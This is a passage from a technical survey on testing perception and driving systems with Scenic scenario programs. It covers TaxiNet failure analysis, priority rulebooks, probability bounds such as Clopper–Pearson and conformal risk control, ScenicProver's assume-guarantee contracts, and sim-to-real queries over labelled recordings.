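| Smallest value from this time on | −4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Always" gives the last row, and "eventually" takes that row's largest value within the first 10 seconds, which is 0.3. If the aircraft had drifted to 2 metres by the end, the result would have been −0.5.

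Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train TaxiNet, so the team could not target known gaps in the training data. The scenario program varied the time, the weather and the starting position. In more than 4,000 random runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, TaxiNet met the specification only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

To find the causes of the failures, the researchers plotted the robustness value against each parameter. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also steered the plane off the runway when the plane started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and simulator images showed that the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings.

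The effect of the clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky. Comparing images from different times, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They wrote a second program with no clouds that varied only the time of day, and ran it in the simulator with and without shadows. The afternoon fluctuations in TaxiNet's performance disappeared when shadows were turned off.

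To find out which component was at fault, they repeated the failed runs using the true distance and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the specification every time, so the errors came from the network, not the controller.

**Retraining.** The researchers then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original, drawn from scenario programs.

| Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
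|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the general program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on images from the whole day removed the dependence on time and cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. For the last network, the researchers placed half of the starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed by several metres. This network also steered less accurately elsewhere than the other two retrained versions.

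Cross-entropy sampling could find the problem area on its own. After about 1,200 runs with the network trained on random scenes, it put about 79% of starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with only 10% in the original program.

Using such failures as extra training data did not help, however. The researchers took the network that had reached 82%, enlarged its training set by a fifth and trained it further. With more general scenes it reached 85%. With scenes from the distribution that cross-entropy sampling had found, it stayed at 82%, and with scenes from the crossing it fell to 73%. SqueezeDet, by contrast, had improved on overlapping cars when they made up 5% of its training images. The difference may be that a partly hidden car is still partly visible, whereas an image of the crossing may contain too little information to locate the centreline.

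The large gain over the original network is convincing, but the smaller differences in the table are less so, because the study reports a single network for each training set and training itself involves chance. The same general program also supplied both training images and test runs, all on one simulated runway. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. (TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.)

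The study also shows how easily a team can discard a parameter that matters. The program originally placed a tyre mark on the runway, but the researchers removed it after finding its effect negligible. In the later work on runtime monitors, skid marks were a major cause of failure.

### Several rules with priorities

A driver may have to cross a lane marking to avoid a cyclist, breaking one rule to satisfy another. Chang and colleagues handle such conflicts with a *rulebook*, a set of rules ordered by priority. Their benchmark, ScenicRules, has 19 rules covering collisions, clearance, speed, progress, comfort and more.

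Each rule a run breaks adds 2<sup>*m*</sup> to its *error value*, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. In a rulebook with four rules, "no collision" might outrank the other three and add 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, while "clearance on the right" outranks none and adds 1. A run that breaks both has an error value of 9. The three rules below "no collision" add 4, 1 and 1, so breaking all of them still counts for less than a collision. The error value depends only on which rules a run breaks, so it also avoids comparing metres with metres per second.

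Giving the rules an order of priority can also help the search. Viswanadha and colleagues sent five other cars towards a junction and set five rules, each requiring the ego to keep its distance from one of them. Cross-entropy sampling found no failures when only a run that broke all five rules counted as one. The bandit sampler used an order of priority, so it could build on runs that broke fewer rules. It found runs that broke four rules when simulations ran one at a time, and all five when several ran in parallel.

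ScenicRules contains 200 programs for common situations and 27 based on Californian reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based planner and a driver trained by reinforcement learning, using a bandit sampler to choose 30 runs per program. In common situations without pedestrians, the planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs and the trained driver in 96.9%. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the figures were 99.3% and 96.5%. These figures count a breach of any rule, which is a low threshold, and are not failure rates. The error values distinguish the two better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the planner averaged 0.470 in those near-accidents and the trained driver 0.252.

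To check the rulebook, Chang and colleagues compared its choices between pairs of driven paths with those of human judges. The rulebook matched the judges about 81% of the time, which is close to what one could expect, since individual judges agree with the majority about 84% of the time. But its choices depend on how the rules are written. When the rulebook checked only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed.

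### Vision language models inside the car

Carmakers are also exploring vision language models, which answer questions about an image in words, to monitor the inside of the car. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) could specify perception directly, because the models had to choose from fixed answers to questions such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, and the program that built the scene already contained the right answer.

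The ISU-Test tool uses its own renderer instead of Scenic, and a score instead of temporal logic. The score is the weighted share of correct answers, where answers about seat belts and children count twice as much as those about the driver's mood or a cola can. A genetic algorithm searches for low-scoring scenes and favours those that differ from earlier ones. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one wrong answer.

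| Model | Random scenes | Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0% | 61.7% |

The search had a larger advantage in finding serious failures. When Sorokin and colleagues lowered the threshold for a failure to a score of 0.8, the share of failures for Gemini was 15.2% with the search and 1.5% with random scenes. Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often made mistakes about the direction of the baby seat, which affects whether an airbag could injure the child. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one.

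Sorokin and colleagues also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby, much as engineers repeat simulated driving failures on a test track. In 89% of the comparisons, the lighter BMW prototype was either right about both the simulated and real versions or wrong about both. That is encouraging, but because the figure includes answers that were correct in both, it could be high even if many of the simulated failures did not recur in the real car.

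## Probability guarantees relative to a scenario program

Random sampling finds fewer failures than a guided search, but it lets an engineer put a limit on how often a system fails. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on a scene from a particular program. If the sampler draws *n* scenes independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* passes and no failures, the engineer can rule out every value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

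*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 300 scenes, the limit is 0.99%. It is approximately 3/*n*, so to lower it to one in a million, the system would have to pass about three million scenes without a failure. At five seconds a scene, that would take one computer nearly six months.

The limit can also be calculated when a few scenes fail. With one failure in 300 scenes, it rises to about 1.6%. The usual method for any number of failures is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which applies the same reasoning to the binomial distribution.

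The 95% confidence level means that the method sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty, not that this system has a 95% chance of being safe. The method requires independent samples, so 300 frames of one video do not count as 300 samples. An engineer who retrains the detector on its failures needs new scenes to test it again, and one who keeps testing until the limit looks good enough will set it too low more than 5% of the time.

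### What happens when the weights change

The limit on failure probability applies to scenes drawn from the program, with the probabilities the program assigns them. If a detector fails in 10% of scenes with heavy rain and 0.5% of all others, and the vehicle meets heavy rain far more often than the program generates it, the detector's failure rate on the road can exceed the limit.

| | Failure rate | Share of program | Share of deployment |
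|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 98% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.69% | 2.4% |

The reweighting used earlier for recall can correct this. In 10,000 scenes from the program, the engineer would expect 20 failures among 200 rainy scenes and 49 among the other 9,800. Weighting each rainy scene by 10 and every other scene by 0.82 gives an overall failure rate of 2.4%.

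The corrected figure is less certain than the original because it depends mostly on 20 failures. A 95% interval for the failure rate in rain runs from about 6% to 15%, and that uncertainty alone puts the overall rate between 1.6% and 3.4%. With only 300 scenes, about six would be rainy. If all 300 passed, the upper limit on the program's overall failure rate would be 1%, but the limit for rain, based on only six scenes, would be 39%.

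Reweighting also assumes that the detector fails equally often in the program's heavy rain and in real heavy rain. That would be false if the program's rain fell mostly by day and real rain mostly at night. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) divides an operational design domain into classes, gives each a probability, and recommends subdividing them until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each class. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, but considers a rough model better than none.

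Reweighting test scenes cannot correct for a condition that the program never generates. If 3% of real driving takes place in snow and the program generates no snow, the tests contain no snowy scenes to weight more heavily. If the detector always fails in snow, the worst case, the 2.4% becomes 0.97 × 2.4% + 3% = 5.3%.

Reweighting also cannot correct errors in the renderer. If simulated rain hides less than real rain does, giving those images more weight does not remove the error. Correcting it requires real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses *prediction-powered inference*, which pairs some real trials with simulations of the same situations and uses the differences to correct the average from a much larger set of simulations. This produces a confidence interval for real performance, although its width still depends on the number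 of real trials.

### Separate limits for separate conditions

An engineer who does not trust any weighting of the conditions can calculate a separate bound for each one. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this for two small vision language models in *Lumos*. Their language, also called Lumos, describes distributions of prompts, and they connected it to Scenic and CARLA to supply road scenes. For each combination of task and weather, they drew 200 scenes and calculated a 95% interval for the share of correct answers.

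| Task | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The effect of rain on Qwen2-VL's answers about turning is far too large to be due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. The turn was always possible, so the correct answer was always yes. In one of the failures, the model replied that a turn was not advisable because of poor visibility, which may be a reasonable answer. Both models also did better in rain on the question about stopping. A confidence interval accounts for sampling uncertainty, but not for whether the specification is the right one to test.

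Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calculated limits for each condition on real photographs. They left the detector itself unchanged and adjusted only its confidence threshold, the score a box needs to count as a detection. For each kind of weather, they took *n* labelled images and chose the highest threshold that satisfied

*n*/(*n* + 1) · *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.2,

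where *R* is the average share of objects missed per image. This technique, *conformal risk control*, guarantees that the detector will miss at most 20% of objects on average in new images from the same condition. With 99 images, for example, *R* may be at most 19.2%.

With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, so the guarantee for the mixture did not hold for fog alone. With separate thresholds, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% in every kind of weather. In another dataset, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting it on night images brought misses back under 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the output useless to a planner. These guarantees don't depend on a renderer, but someone has to collect and label photographs of every condition, which is the work that scenario programs are meant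 to save.

### Splitting the system into components

All of these limits apply to the system as a single unit that passes or fails. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built on Scenic that divides the system into components, so engineers can combine test results with proofs and suppliers' guarantees.

Each component has a typed interface. It lists the inputs the component receives from other components, the outputs it sends them, the sensor values it reads and the actions it takes. The component itself may be readable code or a neural network that nobody can analyse. Here, slightly simplified, is one that takes the median of three distance readings:

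```
component MedianFilter():
    inputs:
        radar: float
        laser: float
        camera: float
    outputs:
        dist: float
    body:
        return {"dist": min(max(radar, laser),
            max(radar, camera), max(laser, camera))}
```

An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component must do. It consists of an assumption *A* and a guarantee *G*, both written in an extension of linear temporal logic that accepts any Scenic expression. A radar's contract might assume that the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide and guarantee

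always |reading − true distance| ≤ 0.1 m.

A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. If a motorcycle is ahead, the radar could return any number without breaking this contract.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

1. Simulation tests. ScenicProver draws a fixed number of scenes from a Scenic program, simulates them and counts the runs that satisfy the contract. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds.
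2. Proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. A valid proof covers every possible run, so the probability is 1. ScenicProver can translate only simple code into Lean, mainly arithmetic without loops.
3. Stated assumptions. The engineer enters a probability and a confidence, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet or a test on a track. ScenicProver takes them on trust.

### Combining the probabilities

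ScenicProver uses rules to combine contracts into a conclusion about the whole system. Under the simplest rule, *refinement*, if one contract implies another, the first contract's probability bound also applies to the second.

For a system to work, several contracts usually have to hold together. Suppose the first holds with probability at least *p*<sub>1</sub> and the second with probability at least *p*<sub>2</sub>. In the worst case their failures never coincide, so both hold with probability at least

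*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1.

When ScenicProver combines two contracts whose limits have confidence *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, the result has confidence *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent. This formula applies to *composition*, which joins the contracts of different components, and to *conjunction* and *strong merge*, which join contracts on the same component. Conjunction keeps the guarantees of both contracts, while strong merge guarantees something only where both assumptions hold. Independence hardly matters at high confidence, since two limits at 99.9% give 99.8% with or without it.

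Vin and colleagues also introduce an operator of their own, the *weak merge*, for contracts that cover different conditions. The merged contract applies when either assumption holds and promises only that at least one of the guarantees will hold. That is a weak promise in general, but nothing is lost if both contracts guarantee the same thing, such as an accurate distance. If the first contract's assumption holds in a share *a* of runs, the merged contract holds with probability at least

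*a* · *p*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) · *p*<sub>2</sub>,

where *p*<sub>2</sub> comes from tests in the remaining runs. With *a* = 0.35, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.93, the result is about 0.95. The formula for strong merge would give 0.93.

In practice, the exact value of *a* may be unknown. If the engineer has proved the first contract, ScenicProver can avoid this problem by sampling scenes from the whole program and checking the assumption in each one. When the assumption depends only on something fixed in the starting scene, such as the weather, ScenicProver counts the scenes that satisfy it as passes and simulates only the others.

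### Emergency braking

The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the median of the three goes to the controller. If the distance is too short, a safety filter overrides the throttle and brakes fully.

The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser has the same guarantee when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median of the radar, laser and camera readings must be too. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres, the radar reads 20.05 and the laser reads 19.95, the median is 19.95 when the camera reads 7 and 20.05 when it reads 90.

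Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean. The two conditions held together in about 35% of the scenes, which therefore needed no simulation, and all eight hours of testing went to the other 65%. ScenicProver then produced an *assurance case*, a structured argument that traces the conclusion back to its evidence. Its main entries are as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|
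| Distance accurate in good conditions | proof, from assumed sensor guarantees | 100% |
| Distance accurate in other conditions | simulation tests | 93.34% |
| Distance accurate overall | weak merge | 95.59% |
| Speedometer accurate | assumed | 100% |
| Controller brakes fully when too close | proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car as expected | assumed | 99% |
| Car stays more than 5 metres behind | composition and proof | 94.59% |

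The last figure, which holds at 99.8% confidence, is 95.59% + 99% − 100%. The case also records a hash of the Scenic program, a short code that changes with the program's text, so a reader can check which distribution the tests used.

For comparison, Vin and colleagues spent another eight hours testing the perception system without the sensor guarantees. This gave a limit of 91.55% for the whole car at the same confidence. With the guarantees, the limit passed that figure within 15 minutes.

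Of the three points gained, however, about two and a half come from a lower failure rate and only half a point from better use of testing time, which increased the number of runs. Without the sensor guarantees, perception failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. With them, it failed in 197 of 3,643 simulated runs, and ScenicProver counted another 1,876 as passes without simulating them, for an overall failure rate of 3.6%. Both percentages should estimate how often perception fails under this program, but the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the simulated radar and laser sometimes broke their guarantees in good conditions, in which case the better limit would not hold even in the simulator. The two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way.

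The conclusion also assumes that both cars travel at no more than 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h) and that the rear car starts from a standstill at a safe distance, so a collision at 50 km/h would not violate the contract.

Vin and colleagues argue that dividing a system into components also saves work later, since engineers need to check only those that have changed. This clearly holds for the proofs, which cover every possible run, but less clearly for the tests, because a new controller may drive the car into situations where perception fails more often.

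### A drone in the wind

A second study gives cleaner evidence for the method. A simulated drone has to fly along a wall, staying more than a metre from both the wall and the ground, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It estimates its position by satellite and by tracking features in camera images. Vin and colleagues assumed that, with good satellite reception and light wind, both estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres and the drone follows its commands closely. These reception and wind conditions held in 53% of scenes.

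After eight hours, the lower limit on the pass rate was 99.81% with this division and 99.61% without it, both at 99.9% confidence. No run failed in either version, so the zero-failure formula reproduces both numbers. The whole-system test had 1,752 passes, and 0.001<sup>1/1752</sup> is 0.9961. The divided version had 1,738 simulated passes and 1,980 scenes covered by proof, and 0.001<sup>1/3718</sup> is 0.9981. Counting the proved scenes as passes roughly doubled the total, which halved the upper limit on the failure rate.

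The proofs took more work in one study than in the other. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, which took a long time, while Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract and Lean checks the proof, so an incorrect proof would be rejected, but this check would not catch a contract that guarantees too little.

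### What the proof covers in a learned camera

Vin and colleagues describe the braking system's camera as a machine-learning component without guarantees, but they simulate it by adding a little Gaussian noise to the true distance, with no neural network or images. The proof for good conditions does not depend on the camera, because the median is accurate whatever the camera returns. In other conditions, the tests measure how well the median works with this idealised camera. A real network might fail in the same heavy rain that blinds the laser, leaving two bad readings out of three. The engineer could use a real network and rerun the tests on rendered images, but the limit would then apply to rendered images rather than real ones. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

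Formal verification of neural networks, by contrast, typically starts from one image and proves that the output stays the same, or nearly so, when no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. The proof covers every such change, which sampling cannot do. But moving a parked car half a metre or adding rain changes many pixels by much more than *ε*. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that limits on pixel changes miss the structure of many real-world effects, which depend on only a few quantities, such as the camera's position. According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), this kind of local robustness is all that anyone can verify for object detectors.

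Some newer work proves limits over the scene itself. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) use the geometry of how a camera forms an image of a known object to build a model that resembles a neural network. They then train networks whose errors in estimating the object's position and orientation have a certified limit. This limit is proved rather than estimated statistically, but the proof needs an exact model of how the object appears in the image, and no model that simple exists for a game engine's rendering of a wet street.

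### Modelling the network's errors

One approach between sampling whole runs and proving facts about images is to measure how often a network makes each kind of error and calculate the consequences. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's runway network, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a finite number of states. For each state, they counted how often TaxiNet returned each estimate on a set of images. They combined these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one, and used it to calculate the chance of straying too far from the centreline.

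Separate models for bright and dark images gave worst-case failure probabilities of 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark over 40 time steps, with the aircraft very likely to start on the centreline and pointing along it. A single model built from all the images gave 30.7%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

Light can also change during a run, possibly in an unknown order, so Watson and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure for any sequence of light conditions. Suppose that if the aircraft's state meets some condition at the start of a stretch of taxiing, the probability of failure over that stretch is at most *ε* in any light, and the state still meets the condition at the end if the aircraft has not failed. Then the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *ε* = 1% and 20 stretches, that is about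 18%. The bound holds for every mixture of bright and dark, so it does not require weights for them.

Watson and colleagues treat the measured error frequencies as exact, although each comes from a limited number of images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues replace each frequency with a confidence interval and calculate the worst case over all the intervals. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates lie within the intervals. The result is a two-part guarantee, such as a 90% probability that the model fits the new environment and, if it does, at least a 95% probability that a run is safe. So far they have tried this on a synthetic navigation task and on a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

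## Checking scenario programs against real-world data

When a detector fails on rendered images, the rendering may be the cause. A game might show wet asphalt with reflections that no real camera records, and a detector that draws false boxes around them could still work well in real rain. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call this a *false alarm* in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. The opposite error, *false confidence*, occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and the system passes a test that it would fail on the road.

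A scenario program describes a scene by positions, angles and manoeuvres instead of pixels. Engineers can therefore use the same description to rebuild the scene with real objects, or to look for it in recordings.

### Restaging simulated cases on a track

Members of the Scenic group tried the first approach in 2020 with Apollo, an open-source driving system. They built a digital twin of GoMentum Station, a test track in Concord, California, in the LGSVL simulator. A Scenic program described a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, and formulas in metric temporal logic defined what counted as safe. VerifAI then searched for unsafe cases. The team staged some of the safe and some of the unsafe cases on the track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

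| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Safe | 6.7% | 93.3% |

The top right figure is the share of false alarms, and the bottom left is the share of false confidence. These percentages are consistent with 5 out of 8 runs and 14 out of 15. With so few runs, the true share of unsafe cases that stay unsafe could be anywhere from 24% to 91%.

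The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it looks, because most simulated cases are usually safe. Suppose a simulator rates 100 cases out of 1,000 as unsafe. At the rates in the table, about 63 of those would be unsafe on the track, but so would 60 of the 900 that passed. Engineers who restaged only the simulated failures would miss nearly half of the real ones. (The team picked its cases instead of drawing them at random, so the rates may not apply to all simulated cases.)

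The car and the pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but the smallest distance between them differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also varied somewhat, because the driving software does not behave identically every time. If a case passes by 20 centimetres in simulation, a small difference in timing is enough to reverse the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report all four combinations of simulated and real results and separate routine cases from those close to the limit.

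A disagreement does not show which part of the simulation was wrong. To look for the cause, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi and Flores Valdez, 2025) compares full simulation and real driving with two intermediate set-ups: a real vehicle connected to a virtual environment, and a mixture of real and virtual surroundings. If a failure disappears when a real vehicle replaces the simulated one, for example, the simulated brakes or steering are a more likely cause than the images.

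Staging is slow, however, because each case needs a track, a vehicle, a crew and suitable weather. Running a thousand variants of a junction in the rain this way would be impractical.

### When a labelled image matches a program

Recordings already contain many real scenes, often with labels. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presented a way to search them with a Scenic program. An engineer who finds a failure in simulation writes a program describing the scenario, retrieves the real images that match, and runs the detector on them.

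The search uses only the labels, so it works equally well for camera images and laser scans. The labels must include each object's type, position and direction, and they must line up with a map of the roads.

In the simplest definition, a label matches a program if the program could generate that scene, meaning that the scene has a probability or density above zero. The set of all such scenes is the *support* of the program's distribution. Real labels need two allowances. They may lack some properties that the program sets, such as a car's colour, so the comparison covers only the properties that both have. A street may also contain objects that the program does not mention. The definition therefore asks for an *object correspondence*, a function *C* that assigns a different recorded object to each object in the program. The label matches if the program can generate some scene in which

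value of *f* for *o* = recorded value of *f* for *C*(*o*)

for every object *o* in the program and every shared property *f*.

This definition ignores the weights in a program, so a scene that the program would generate once in a million draws matches just as well as a typical one. Normal distributions are a particular problem because they give every value nonzero density. If a program places a car `Normal(2, 0.1)` metres to the left of another, a car 50 metres to the left also matches. A truncated normal distribution avoids this.

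Exact values cause the opposite problem. The program for the badly parked car places it exactly 0.5 metres from the kerb, and no real car will be at that precise distance. Before using the program as a query, an engineer would have to replace `0.5` with a range, which would also allow for small errors in the labels.

### Searching single images

To check a label, Kim and colleagues translate the program into constraints for an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values of the unknown quantities satisfy a set of formulas. (SMT stands for *satisfiability modulo theories*.) One large formula for the whole program proved too hard to solve for anything beyond toy examples, so they check one property at a time. Take a program with a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the ego and outside any junction:

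1. The solver checks whether the ego's recorded position is on a road.
2. The algorithm treats that position as fixed, and the solver checks whether the program allows the ego's recorded direction there.
3. The solver checks whether some distance between 4 and 10 metres puts the second car where the label says it is.
4. It checks the second car's direction.
5. The algorithm tests the requirement that the car is outside the junction.

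As soon as a check fails, the algorithm rules out that correspondence and every other one that begins with the same assignments, then tries the rest. The solver has to check some properties together. For example, if a program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb, the label contains the cars but not the spot, so the solver has to find one spot that fits both.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 700 images recorded in Boston from nuScenes, a public dataset of labelled drives. Three people searched the same images by hand, and an image counted as a human match only if all three selected it.

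| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing across or towards the ego | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction ahead | 5 | 7 |
| Ego driving against the traffic, another vehicle close by | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on and 20 more. Twelve of these were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of inaccurate labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in a junction instead of on the pavement beside it. In total, 61 of the 69 images it returned (88%) were correct.

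The automated search was not obviously faster than a person. Each scenario took between 7 and 40 minutes of computing, while the people needed about an hour for all five. But a computer can run overnight, and several can split a large dataset. Kim and colleagues had excluded images with more than four objects to help the human searchers, so the test images were easier than most city scenes.

### Recordings of moving traffic

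A single image cannot show a car braking or changing lanes, so *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to *label traces*, the labels of a recording over time. At each time step, a trace contains observations, such as positions and lanes, and each object's manoeuvre, such as "follow lane". If a manoeuvre is uncertain, the trace can list several possibilities.

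Let *x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> be the observations and *y*<sub>0</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub> the manoeuvres of all the objects. Let *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x*<sub>j</sub>) be the set of manoeuvres that the program could produce at step *j* after those observations. For a given correspondence, the trace matches if

*x*<sub>0</sub> is in the support of the program's starting distribution, and *y*<sub>j</sub> is in *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x*<sub>j</sub>) for every *j*.

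The program only has to allow the observed manoeuvres in the observed situations. It does not have to predict how quickly a real car brakes or turns, because the positions after the first frame come from the recording.

The scenario may occur only in the middle of a recording, so the engineer chooses a minimum number of steps, and the algorithm slides a window of that length along the recording. If the window is too short, almost anything matches. With a window of one step, a car that follows its lane for an instant could count as a complete overtaking scenario.

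Kim and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a car that changes lanes to avoid a stationary one. Here is their program, slightly shortened and in current syntax:

```
behavior EgoBehavior():
    try:
        do FollowLane()
    interrupt when (distance from self to otherCar) < Range(1, 15):
        do LaneChange()

ego = new Car on road, with behavior EgoBehavior()
otherCar = new Car on visible ego.lane,
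    with behavior Stationary()
```

The algorithm first translates each behaviour into a *state machine*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The ego's machine has one state for following the lane and one for changing lanes. A *guard* is a condition on a move between states, in this case that the distance is less than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres. The machines are hierarchical, so a state can contain another machine, just as a Scenic behaviour can call another behaviour.

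The recording does not contain that threshold, so the solver checks whether any permitted value would make the guard true, and whether any would make it false. Beyond 15 metres the guard is always false, and the ego must follow its lane. Between 1 and 15 metres the guard could be true or false, so the algorithm keeps both states as possibilities.

Suppose a recording contains two cars for five steps, and the engineer asks for a match of five steps. The algorithm first tries car 1 as the ego. Car 1 never moves, and the program does not allow a stationary ego, so this correspondence fails. It then tries car 2:

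| Step | Distance (m) | Program allows for the ego | Recorded manoeuvre of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 | follow or change lane | follow lane |
| 2 | 10 | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 | follow or change lane | follow lane |

After each step, the algorithm discards any state that is inconsistent with the recording. At least one state remains after every step, and car 1 is stationary throughout, as the program requires of the other car. The recording therefore matches the program if its starting scene does.

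The recording would also have matched if car 2 had followed its lane for all five steps, because the threshold could have been 1 metre every time. A match means only that the recording is consistent with the program, so the recording may not contain the lane change that interests the engineer. Narrowing the threshold to `Range(10, 15)` would force the lane change to begin before the cars are 10 metres apart.

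### Accuracy, speed and the limits of the theorem

Kim and colleagues wrote programs for four scenarios, including this one and an unprotected left turn, and tested each on five clips from nuScenes. They compared the algorithm with two vision language models from 2024, which newer models now outperform.

| | Algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
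| Average time (seconds) | 0.06 | 41.19 | 6.33 |

With 20 clips, these accuracies amount to 16, 12 and 9 correct answers. The algorithm's true accuracy could be between 56% and 94%, and its lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differed. The language models received only camera images and an English description, and an answer counted as correct only if they also identified the right objects. The algorithm received the positions and lanes as labels.

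The algorithm's time of 0.06 seconds does not include producing the labels. People had already labelled the nuScenes objects, and a separate neural network classified their manoeuvres. The network's misclassifications caused the algorithm's errors. In one clip, a car turned left, but the network switched its label from a left turn to a right turn partway through.

On simulated recordings of 20 to 100 steps, the search time grew roughly in proportion to the recording's length. It grew exponentially with the number of objects, and a program with eight objects exceeded the 10-second limit. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair eight program objects with eight recorded ones. On a busy street with 30 recorded cars, a program for two cars has 870 possible correspondences, and one for eight has about 236 billion. The algorithm can rule out objects that are of the wrong type or visible too briefly.

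Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports a match exactly when one exists under their definition. The proof assumes that the translation into state machines is correct, and it does not establish whether the labels are accurate. It also covers only *memoryless* behaviours, in which the conditions for the next manoeuvre depend only on the current observations. The method therefore cannot handle a program in which a driver waits until two pedestrians have crossed, because the driver has to remember the first. It also does not support `while` loops or direct throttle commands, so an engineer would have to rewrite the earlier `PullOut` behaviour in terms of manoeuvres before searching for it.

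### Queries without a scenario program

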